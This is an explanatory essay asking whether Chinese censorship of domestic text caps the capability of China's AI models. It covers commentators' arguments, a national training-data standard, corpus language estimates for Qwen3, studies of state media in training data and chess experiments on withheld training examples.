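# Does censorship of domestic text limit how capable a country's AI models can become?

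## The claim that censorship caps AI progress

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from an enormous quantity of existing text. The American company OpenAI made such models famous when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 journalists were asking whether China could build an equal. Censorship was one reason for doubt. China's government blocks many foreign websites through a filtering system that outsiders call the Great Firewall, its censors delete posts that offend the ruling Communist Party, and state media supply the official account of events. The argument was that models learn from text, so a state that censors its own text would end up with weaker models.

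Information control is state action that removes, blocks or discourages text, or that fills the public record with official text. The ceiling claim is that this control sets an upper limit on how capable a country's AI models can become. China is the main test because it has both strict control and an AI industry big enough to compete with the American one.

### How developers make a language model

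Developers first collect a corpus, the text from which the model will learn. Most of it usually comes from the open web, with books, scientific papers and computer code added. Software then splits the corpus into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of one.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 25 per cent and about 0.69 if it was 50 per cent. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Repeating this over trillions of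 tokens teaches the model a great deal because, for example, it can predict the last line of a worked equation more easily if it can do the algebra.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training, which uses sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers to shape how it responds, reasons and refuses. They then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. Language-agnostic benchmarks, such as mathematics or coding, have answers that do not depend on knowing a particular country or culture, while culture-specific benchmarks test that knowledge. A model could do well on mathematics and badly on Chinese history, so the claim that "censorship weakens Chinese AI" has no definite meaning unless it is tied to a particular test.

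Less text can mean a weaker model. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase the training text, the model's size and the computing power together. Each doubling removes less error than the one before, so a modest cut to a very large corpus should raise the average error only slightly. The loss matters more if the missing pages were the only source of some knowledge. A model can still learn arithmetic from the many pages that remain, but it cannot recount a protest that censors have erased from every page in the corpus.

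### Three routes from control to weakness

The most obvious way censorship could limit AI progress is by making text scarce. Censors delete and block posts, and people who expect deletion stop writing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this mechanism only for censors' own automatic systems, which have fewer examples of dissent to learn from when dissent is suppressed. Posts from foreign platforms could fill part of the gap, but they are less useful because political talk inside China has its own style. The extreme case would be a rule that models may learn only from approved texts. Warden (2023), in *What happens when the real Young Lady’s Illustrated Primer lands in China?*, considered that option and thought it daunting, since training needs so much data and somebody would have to label all of it.

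Censorship can also distort a corpus that remains huge, because official accounts outnumber the others and a model trained to predict text will reproduce those proportions. This affects models built outside China too. In *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English from GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models. If slanted Chinese text is a handicap, it affects every developer who collects that text, and China's disadvantage relative to its rivals is smaller than it looks.

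A chatbot can avoid sensitive topics without any shortage of training text. *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, Yu's early 2024 test of Chinese chatbots, describes two tools that developers probably use to satisfy the regulator. They fine-tune the model (a form of post-training) until its answers fit "core socialist values", and they add a keyword filter that forces the user to restart the conversation when a forbidden name or topic appears. The filter is separate from the model, so it cannot make the model less capable. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and it is an open question whether training a model to evade questions about Tiananmen Square also worsens its answers about chemistry.

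### Four versions of the claim

Writers on this subject often slide between claims of very different strength. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. A hard ceiling. Information control fixes a level that a country's models cannot pass in any ability, mathematics and programming included, however much the developers spend.
2. Slower or costlier progress. The models can reach any given level, but later than they would have without control, or at a higher price.
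3. Weakness only in censored subjects. The models do worse on matters that the state polices, such as modern Chinese history, and lose nothing elsewhere.
4. No measurable effect. Whatever control does to the corpus, no test of ability detects a difference.

Chinese models would be behind on any given day whether they had hit a hard ceiling or were only progressing more slowly, so telling the two apart requires tracking them over time. If they had hit a ceiling, the frontier gap, the time by which a model trails the best one available, would keep growing, whereas with slower progress it could stay steady. In August 2026 BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, relayed an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the gap was about seven months. A shortage of advanced chips could explain a lag like that as well as censorship could.

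### Roach and the doubts of 2023

The first doubts appeared before Baidu, the Chinese search company, had released its chatbot Ernie. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) called the technology's outlook in China unclear because of the censorship system, but hardly developed this worry into an argument. A day later Matsakis (2023), in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, listed censorship as one obstacle among several, along with new regulations, American limits on chip exports, the emigration of researchers and a research culture tied closely to profit. Her concern was with output, because a company that must censor takes a serious risk by releasing a program whose answers nobody can predict. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told her that China would probably recreate something like ChatGPT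 fairly quickly, if perhaps not quite as good, which would be only a mild slowdown.

The argument about data itself came in March, when Al Jazeera's *China wants AI to rival ChatGPT. Censorship makes that tricky* said that the censorship apparatus left a chatbot with "a severely limited pool of information to rely on". Yet the same article reported that Baidu had gathered text for Ernie from both sides of the firewall, including Wikipedia and Reddit, because it could not otherwise assemble enough suitable data. These statements are in tension, because a company that collects text from beyond the firewall is not limited to what citizens can open in a browser. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University further complicated the argument by noting that ChatGPT handled Mandarin very capably after learning mostly from English.

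*Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, made the claim more flatly. It said the material for training Chinese rivals to ChatGPT is "severely limited" because most of the web lies behind the Great Firewall, and that this will hardly change while the Communist Party governs. Read literally, that is a permanent limit on the supply of training data and comes close to a hard ceiling. The post also reproduced an editorial aside, signed Jordan, with the opposite hunch, that the quality of discussion in a language might not determine how good its models are.

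Stephen Roach, an economist then teaching at Yale and a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, made the fullest early statement of the claim in *The AI moment of truth for Chinese censorship* (2023). He was responding to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who had argued in 2018 that China's strength in applying AI to masses of data would erode America's lead in discovery. Roach thought language models undermined that forecast because their value depends on the scale of the knowledge in the text they process. Chinese internet users cannot look up the Cultural Revolution, the killings of June 1989, the Hong Kong demonstrations of 2019 and much else. By removing such material, Roach wrote, the censors had "narrowed and distorted the body of information" available for training, which would reduce China's ability to profit from the AI revolution. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of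 China, had also issued draft rules that April, and Roach expected that the harder it tried to control what chatbots produce, the less they would produce. His argument combines all three routes without distinguishing them.

Roach's evidence does not fully support his conclusion, and he conceded that nobody could quantify the effect "with any precision". He cited the 2022 ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on liberty. China received 2 points out of 35 on limits to online content, against an average of 20 across the 70 countries rated. That score measures what people may read and publish, not what companies may collect. Roach also pointed to the disappointing first showing of Ernie and other Chinese chatbots, but a late start would explain that equally well. Finally, he cited NewsGuard, a service that rates the reliability of news, which found that ChatGPT-3.5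 gave more false information in Chinese than in English. But ChatGPT is American, so whatever was wrong with the Chinese text affected OpenAI's model too.

The body of his essay does not make clear whether he thought censorship set a hard ceiling on Chinese models or only slowed their progress. He wrote that China would "suffer" and face a "constraint", but he named neither a level that Chinese models could not pass nor a length of delay. His closing line, that "state censorship encumbers China with small language models", leans towards a ceiling.

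### The reply, and the arguments of 2024

The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post also ran Roach's essay, as *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*. Some months later it printed a rebuttal, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, by Marianne Lu, an undergraduate in international relations at Stanford. Lu argued that censorship constrains only one use of language models, public chatbots, while most of the economic and military gain will come from uses in industry. Her example was a model that the telecoms company Huawei had built with a mining group to help prevent rock bursts and to raise an alarm when cameras spot anomalies in the mine cars, tasks that don't involve political speech. She thought that poor access to chips and the loss of top researchers to the United States would hold China back more than censorship, and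 she noted that the regulator had softened its draft rules before they took effect.

This is the third version of the claim, that censorship weakens models only in censored subjects, with the addition that the weakness hardly matters. It answers the fear about output well. It is a weaker answer to Roach's point about data, because Lu never addressed whether a censored corpus makes a model worse at everything. The mining example does not settle that question either, because a program that reads camera signals from a mine car needs little of the text that censors remove.

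The Decoder's *China's race to dominate AI may be hindered by its censorship agenda*, from early 2024, did address data, and more carefully than most. According to the article, the government's safest course would be to strip every critical topic from the training text. The state had already released a politically approved data set, but it was far too small to train a capable model on its own. Similar curated sets have continued to appear; Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, discussed one named Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. The article concluded that a restricted corpus would probably be a competitive disadvantage if scaling laws continued to hold. This would be a hard ceiling only for developers who had to train on approved text alone, and Baidu's use of Reddit suggests that they did not have to.

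By July 2024 the emphasis had moved from missing text to extra work. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* drew on *Financial Times* and *Wall Street Journal* reports about the reviews that the regulator demanded. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers. Axios reasoned that developers train more slowly when they must comb their data for sensitive material, and that time and computing power spent on political guardrails cannot go into better models. This is the clearest form of the second version of the claim, and the mechanism is believable. But Axios gave no figure for the delay, and the extra work could ruin a start-up while barely affecting Alibaba.

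Yu's test, from the same year, supports the third version. She put seven political statements and four open-ended questions to four Chinese models, Tongyi Qianwen, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi. Where possible, she compared the version on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, with the one Chinese users see. On questions that did not trigger censorship, the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT. On sensitive questions, quality sometimes collapsed. When asked whether China has the rule of law, Qianwen gave a fairly coherent answer on Hugging Face but produced phrases such as "the rule of Frosty" on its Chinese platform. The test used few questions and only one team judged the answers, so it can illustrate this pattern but not measure it. It also included no mathematics or coding, where a general loss of ability would be easiest to see.

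### The data-shortage warnings of 2025 and 2026

HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, a repost of a 2025 essay, describes shortfalls in Chinese data as "a technological ceiling imposed by authoritarian control over information". This is the plainest statement of the first version of the claim. The essay attributes the shortfalls to a small and shrinking Chinese share of the web, public databases that the authorities have closed or restricted, and the refusal of companies such as Tencent and ByteDance to share their platforms' data. But only the database closures and restrictions are clearly state control. Commercial rivalry would keep companies from sharing their data under any government.

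Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, reached the same conclusion in C4ISRNET's *Inside China, artificial intelligence is a snake eating its own tail* (2026). He based his case on model collapse, the degradation that sets in when successive models learn from the output of earlier ones. Buccino argued that the remedy is fresh human writing, which the Great Firewall shuts out, so Chinese models will decay faster than Western ones. His argument depends on the premise that Chinese training data contains no criticism of the government at all. Yu, however, had described data sets that included text disparaging the Party, which was why developers needed fine-tuning and filters. If the premise is false, Chinese developers can draw on the same foreign human writing as everyone else.

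The shortage of Chinese training data had become a mainstream topic by the summer of 2026, but censorship had largely dropped out of the discussion. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) blamed the small Chinese share of the web, closed platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, and publishers who had begun to forbid AI training on their books. It reported that Chinese developers already pay more per useful token than Western ones. The article attributes slower or costlier progress to causes other than information control, so it does not support Roach's claim. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, reported that some analysts considered language data a "more winnable" arena for China than chips, given American export restrictions, though scarcity and poor quality remained problems.

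Writers who still saw censorship as a limitation in 2026 mostly granted that the Chinese models were good. *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), an August summary by the Indian news agency IANS of an article in the journal East Asia Forum, presents censorship as a serious limitation of models that are "cheap and capable" but distrusted by many governments and users. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) revisits the forecasts of 2023 and includes two people who drew opposite lessons. James Wang, an investor, saw no inherent difference between Chinese and American development: "The data everyone uses is largely the same." His view is close to the fourth version, no measurable effect, at least for the training corpus. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, held that political censorship shapes what a model learns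 in training, so that falsehoods leak into non-political domains and inevitably lower the model's general quality. She did not claim a hard ceiling on capability, but her view contradicts the third version. If she is right, censored models should also do worse on subjects that censors ignore.

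## What information control does to Chinese text, and what Chinese labs train on

Most of the commentators who expected censorship to hold back Chinese AI took two things for granted: that Chinese models learn mainly from Chinese text, and that the censors have already been through it. Direct evidence now exists on both. The government has published detailed rules on training data, a team of social scientists has searched a large Chinese web corpus for official text, and two researchers at the Japanese company CyberAgent have estimated how much of one leading Chinese corpus was in Chinese at all. The corpus belongs to Qwen3, a 2025 model from the technology company Alibaba. (Yu tested an earlier Qwen under its Chinese name, Tongyi Qianwen.)

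### The rules for training data

The rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology…* (2025) covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, but companies can't easily ignore it because it is partly meant to support the tests and registration that public chatbots go through. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are listed among the organisations that drafted it.

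Its main restriction is a test of each data source, which can be a web domain, a company that supplies data or an open dataset. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample, and if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" it may not collect from that source. An appendix lists the 29 kinds of risk that make content "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting, the company must sample the data again, and it may not train on the source if it fails this second test.

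Because the threshold applies to whole sources, it can remove far more than the offending pages. If 40,000 pages of a million-page website offend, the site passes and the company can keep the other 960,000. If 60,000 offend, the company loses the whole site, including 940,000 acceptable pages. A Chinese-language newspaper abroad that regularly attacks the Party would probably fail, and the company would lose the paper's football reports too. An encyclopedia or a programming forum should pass easily, since politics is a small part of either.

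Even after data passes the test, companies must filter all of it before use, with keywords, classification models or manual spot checks, to remove any remaining illegal and unhealthy material. This applies to English text as well as Chinese, so documents from abroad are not exempt from China's content rules.

The standard does allow foreign data, however. A company that needs it must ensure that foreign and domestic data are "reasonably combined", but the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" here means anything from outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The same clause requires several sources for each language and mentions English alongside Chinese, so the drafters evidently expected companies to train on English.

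Some nonpolitical clauses look harsher on paper than the political test. Companies must get consent from people whose personal information appears in the data, and they must not infringe copyright or scrape sites that forbid it. Ordinary web pages are full of names, so a company that followed the consent rule exactly would probably lose more text to it than to the political test. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

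The state applies a stricter political test to the datasets it promotes. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that technical standards from August 2025 define a "high-quality dataset" partly by its "correct" viewpoint and exclude content that violates socialist core values. The training-data clauses of GB/T 45654-2025 do not require companies to train only on such datasets.

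### How much Chinese text there is

Writers on the data shortage usually say that Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of the web, a figure The Next Web repeated in August 2026. It comes from W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites. English had 49.5 per cent that month, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These are shares of websites, so a shop's home page counts as much as Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site with a vast number of pages. Chinese users do much of their writing on a few very large platforms, so counting sites understates how much they write.

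Counting documents gives Chinese a share three to four times as large. Researchers usually count them in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that developers in many countries use for training. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 of its documents longer than 1,000 characters and classed 4.1 per cent as Chinese. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, used the language label attached to each record and found 5.19 per cent. Wang and Zhi (2024), in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, an article from a Chinese research institute calling for better AI datasets, gave 4.8 per cent.

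| Source of the figure | What it counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, as quoted by The Next Web | Websites | 1.3% | 49.5% |
| Takase and Honda | Common Crawl documents over 1,000 characters | 4.1% | 43.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Common Crawl records, by language label | 5.19% | 45.14% |

The 1,000-character minimum may explain part of the difference between the two Common Crawl figures. Chinese uses fewer characters than English to express the same content, so the minimum excludes more Chinese pages.

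These measures don't cover what people write inside apps or show how much Chinese text would exist without censorship. As a crude comparison, Japanese accounts for about 5 per cent of websites and 4.2 per cent of the documents that Takase and Honda sampled, almost the same as Chinese, although China has more than ten times Japan's population. By this comparison, the open Chinese web is small on every measure, and something must be keeping Chinese writing off it.

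### Why usable Chinese text is scarce

Censorship is one possible cause of China's shortage of training data, and closed platforms such as WeChat are another. Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation*, attributes the shortage to business incentives, copyright, privacy law and the poor use of public records. Chinese copyright law lists 13 situations in which people may use a work without permission, and training a model is not clearly one of them. Metaso, an AI search company, stopped listing papers from CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic articles, after CNKI accused it of infringement. Lin notes that public records are hard to obtain because each locality licenses its own on its own terms.

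Lin does not list political censorship as a cause. The omission is only weak evidence that censorship matters little, because the article appeared in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, where an author has good reason not to mention it.

Chinese web text contains more spam than an outsider would guess. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1 per cent of the Chinese text in one Common Crawl release for each year from 2021 to 2026. They built a vocabulary from each sample by repeatedly merging the characters that most often occur together, so that stock phrases became single tokens. A language model with access to search results then sorted the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution, such as pornography and gambling. In the 2026 sample, pollution made up 79.52 per cent of the tokens they counted, and pornography alone made up 68.72 per cent. The share of spam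 in running text must be lower, because they counted only tokens of three or more Chinese characters and most Chinese words are shorter. The measured share also varies widely between years, falling from 62.90 per cent in 2023 to 34.83 per cent in 2024.

Developers can remove nearly all of this pollution. By the same measure, it was below 1 per cent in five curated Chinese corpora, including SkyPile, released by the developers of the Chinese model Skywork, and CCI3, the predecessor of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 that Cowhig discussed. Cleaning leaves much less text than the size of the raw crawl suggests, but the loss has little to do with political control. Pornography is illegal in China, but developers elsewhere remove it too, so part of what the national standard forces Chinese companies to delete is text that developers would not want anyway.

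Alibaba's research institute has published evidence that state control itself reduces the supply of Chinese text. In its 2024 *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, Fu, Wang and colleagues complained that the authorities' heavy reliance on deletion had left few good public texts that express Chinese values. They also reported that courts were publishing far fewer judgments. The official website added more than 23 million in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, up to December, and a new national database, due to open in January 2024, was for court staff only. Keeping judgments from the public is information control, even if the motive has nothing to do with AI.

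Yet the same white paper argues that the shortage of Chinese text is not an important limit on Chinese models, because facts are the same in any language and developers can translate them. Translation can't supply text that carries Chinese values, though, and the paper does expect a weakness there. Later, in a passage asking the government for looser rules, it says the short supply of training data had to some extent slowed China's efforts to catch up. The two claims are in tension. The paper supports neither with a measurement, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of the shortage is due to censorship.

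### State text in Chinese web data

Information control also adds text to the corpus. The most thorough evidence is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the first of its six studies, the researchers looked for official text in open training data. They took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these with 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus that draws on Common Crawl.

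The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data* describes the comparison. The researchers cut each document into sequences of five words and scored the overlap between two documents from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. People who read such pairs generally suspected that one text had copied from the other, or both from a third.

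Two collections of text written or dictated by the state matched 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times as many as CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent and was highest for plenums of the Party's Central Committee. The rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. Official wording spreads by copying, so a developer could not remove it by blocking government sites. The true share is probably higher than 1.64 per cent, because the two collections hold only some of what the state writes or dictates.

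Commercial developers do not disclose their training data, so for the second study the researchers tested what models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised. They chose 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for ordinary Chinese web text.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had seen little Chinese. They used three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of CulturaX. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.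 The other two sets had the same effect, but a weaker one. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democratic country. Some of the effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 was asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that did not concern China, the split was about even. With a language model as judge, the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, so greater scale did not remove the slant. The fifth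 study found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study went beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues rely on the six studies together because each alone allows other explanations.

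All six results concern slant. The researchers did not test mathematics, coding or any other general ability, so their results cannot show that official text makes a model weaker. Official text makes up about one document in sixty overall but nearly one in four on some political subjects, so it should distort a model's account of the Central Committee far more than its knowledge of chemistry. That fits the third version of the claim, weakness only in censored subjects, better than it fits a hard ceiling. A developer who uses more Chinese text will take in more of the state's wording, and Alibaba may have bought some directly. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on openness, notes that Alibaba appears to have signed a data-licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster.

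### The languages Qwen3 learned from

Alibaba has published the size of the Qwen3 corpus but not the share of each language. The company's technical report, quoted by Stanford CRFM, gives 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Trillions of them came from text recognition on PDF-like documents, and trillions more were synthetic data written by earlier Qwen models. The first stage of pretraining used over 30 trillion tokens, and the second used about 5 trillion of higher quality, with more science, code and reasoning. Alibaba received no credit for disclosing what it crawled, what it licensed or which public datasets it used. Fu and colleagues gave slightly more detail about an earlier Qwen, writing that its data was mainly Chinese and English, that the Chinese came largely from Zhihu and from Baidu's encyclopedia and question-and-answer site, and that very little came from government.

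Takase and Honda found a way to estimate the mix of languages in a model's training data without access to that data. A pretrained model has learned to predict its corpus, so if a fifth of the documents are Chinese, the model should write in Chinese about a fifth of the time when given no prompt. They had each model generate 100,000 unprompted sequences of 1,000 tokens, choosing each token according to the model's own probabilities, and then used fastText to identify the language of the results.

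| Corpus | English | Chinese | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 3.8% |

On these estimates, Qwen3 was trained on about three times as much English as Chinese. Alibaba still used a far larger share of Chinese than the American companies did. The extra Chinese mostly replaced English when compared with Llama 3.1, and almost entirely replaced other languages when compared with Gemma 3, which had almost the same share of English.

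To check the method, the researchers compared their estimate of Llama 2's language mix with the figures Meta had published. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two lists put each pair of languages in the same order. It is 1 if the order matches for every pair and minus 1 if it matches for none. The result was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 13-billion one. If no languages tie, 0.80 means that nine pairs out of ten are in the same order in both lists.

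That is a good result for such a simple method, but it confirms only the order of the languages, so the estimate for English could still be off by ten percentage points. Llama 2 is also an easy case, because about 90 per cent of its corpus was English. For LLM-jp, a Japanese project whose corpus has a large second language, as Qwen's does, the correlation was 0.61 for one model and 0.63 for another, though the researchers could only approximate that corpus by sampling it. FastText identifies human languages, so it has to classify computer code as one of them, and some of the "English" may be code. The Qwen3 figure comes from a small model with 4 billion parameters, but this should matter less because Alibaba's report describes a single dataset for all Qwen3 models.

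The estimate is therefore not reliable enough to support a figure as precise as 73.4 per cent. Still, Chinese would be the majority only if its true share were more than double the estimate, which seems unlikely. A larger limitation is that Qwen was the only Chinese model family in the comparison, and DeepSeek or others may have chosen a different mix.

### The official figure of 60 per cent

Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, described a very different mix at a government press conference in August 2025. According to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, he said that most domestic models were now trained on datasets that were more than 60 per cent Chinese, and that for some the share was as high as 80 per cent.

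The two figures can both be true, because "most domestic models" covers a large number of models. China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). If each counts once, Liu's statement could hold even if every leading lab were an exception. Many of the 1,509 may also be existing open-weight models that a company adapted with its own industrial or customer data. That data would probably be Chinese, and the foreign text from the original pretraining might not be counted.

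Liu may also have meant data from China rather than data in Chinese. The two differ, since 32.8 per cent of websites hosted in China are in English, according to W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026). A different unit of measurement can't explain the gap. For Qwen3's estimated mix to become 60 per cent Chinese and 40 per cent English, the average Chinese token would have to count for nearly five times as much as the average English one, and no ordinary measure, whether characters, words or bytes, would do that.

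Liu's agency exists partly to build up the domestic supply of data, so it has a reason to stress the Chinese share. Its figures on volume also need care. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that such datasets had reached 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) by the end of June 2026. At about four bytes a token, the whole Qwen3 corpus would take up around 0.14 petabytes. The official datasets are more than ten thousand times as large, so they must consist mostly of things like images, measurements and machine records. Their growth therefore doesn't show how much text is available to train language models.

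### What censorship could remove from a corpus like Qwen3's

The language estimate makes it possible to put a rough size on the loss. If 22.8 per cent of 36 trillion tokens were Chinese, that is about 8.2 trillion. Suppose that censorship removed 5 per cent of them. (The figure is only an illustration and has no connection with the 5 per cent threshold in the national standard.) The loss would be 0.41 trillion tokens, or 1.1 per cent of the corpus:

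0.228 × 0.05 = 0.0114

If the 22.8 per cent was measured after the removal, the loss is slightly larger, about 1.2 per cent of the original corpus. Censorship would have to remove 44 per cent of the Chinese text to shrink Alibaba's corpus by a tenth. A model with the 60 per cent Chinese share that Liu described would lose 3 per cent of its corpus if 5 per cent of the Chinese text were removed.

The filters also apply to English, where even a small percentage cut removes a lot of text because English makes up most of the corpus. Removing 1 per cent of English documents would shrink the corpus by about 0.7 per cent, assuming the removed documents are of average length. How much English text Chinese companies actually filter out is unknown.

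This arithmetic leaves out text that nobody wrote because they expected the censors to delete it. To get some idea of how much that could matter, suppose, as an extreme case, that without censorship Alibaba would have had twice as much Chinese text and used all of it. The corpus would then have been 44.2 trillion tokens, and the real one is 19 per cent smaller than that. A developer probably would not use everything available, since the language mix is partly a choice. Alibaba also found a great deal of Chinese text despite the censors. Zhang and colleagues put the Chinese part of a monthly Common Crawl release at about a terabyte, which is at most some 330 billion Chinese characters before spam is removed. Even if every character were a separate token, Alibaba's 8.2 trillion Chinese tokens would be about 25 times that amount.

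Even a loss of 1.1 per cent could remove a whole subject. If the lost text included every Chinese-language account of the killings of June 1989, the model could learn about them only from text in other languages that had passed the company's own filters.

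## What a model loses when part of its training data is withheld

Nobody can measure how Qwen3 would differ if it had been trained on the text that Chinese censors removed. But researchers can delete one subject from an ordinary corpus, train a model on the rest and compare it with a model trained on the full corpus. Most of them do this for safety, for example to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. Their results are the closest available test of how censoring a corpus affects a model and whether the damage extends beyond the deleted subject.

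### Withholding one skill

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind, using chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text. Chess is the easiest to follow because a program can check every answer. The chess models learned to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, with one token per move. In about 7 per cent of positions the player is in check, meaning the king is under attack and only moves that end the attack are legal.

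The researchers kept the games complete but left out the training penalty wherever the next move was a reply to check, so the model got no correction when it predicted those replies wrongly. They varied the fraction f of these penalties that they kept, from f = 0, which withholds all of them, to f = 1, which is ordinary training.

Competence measures the skill as the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. Background loss measures general progress as the average penalty, in nats, on everything else. Comparing models at the same background loss separates the effect of the missing examples from differences in overall model quality.

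A small model that kept 10 per cent of the penalties on a skill's examples reached a competence of 0.70 only after its background loss had fallen a further 0.40 nats. Dropping as many penalties at random positions caused no delay, so the delay came from removing the skill's own examples and not from the smaller amount of training. It was nearly the same for models of 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters.

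Censors delete whole documents, so Marosi and Antal also removed entire games that contained a check. The resulting delay was 78 to 87 per cent as long as when they left out penalties down to the same share, even though the model could no longer read the replies.

Some chess models were trained only on games without checks. When first tested on positions with a check, they still ranked the move the player actually chose highest among the legal replies 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models and 29 per cent for random choice. Most of the skill of choosing a good reply had therefore come from games without checks. But the models had not reliably learned the rule that a player must get out of check. They gave legal replies only about half of their total probability, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for fully trained models.

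### How large the loss is

A short calculation gives the size of the loss at a single test position. Marosi and Antal assume that the model predicts moves in proportion to how often they followed similar positions in training. Some of those similar positions are the skill's own examples, which count with weight f. The others come from the rest of the corpus and count with a weight w. Let a be the share of the skill's own examples that suggest a legal reply, and let b and u be the shares of the rest that suggest a legal reply and an unsafe one. The skill's own examples, by assumption, never suggest an unsafe move. The odds of a legal reply, its probability divided by that of an unsafe move, are then

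odds(f) = (f·a + w·b) / (w·u)

Dividing this by the odds under ordinary training, odds(1), cancels w·u. Dividing top and bottom by a, and writing τ for w·b/a, leaves

odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The logarithm of the odds therefore shifts by ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ)), where f is the fraction of the skill's examples kept and τ is the support from the rest of the corpus relative to the support from the skill's full set of examples. At f = 0 the ratio is τ/(1 + τ), so the researchers could find τ by comparing a model trained on all of the skill's examples with one trained on none. The formula then predicts the shift for every fraction in between.

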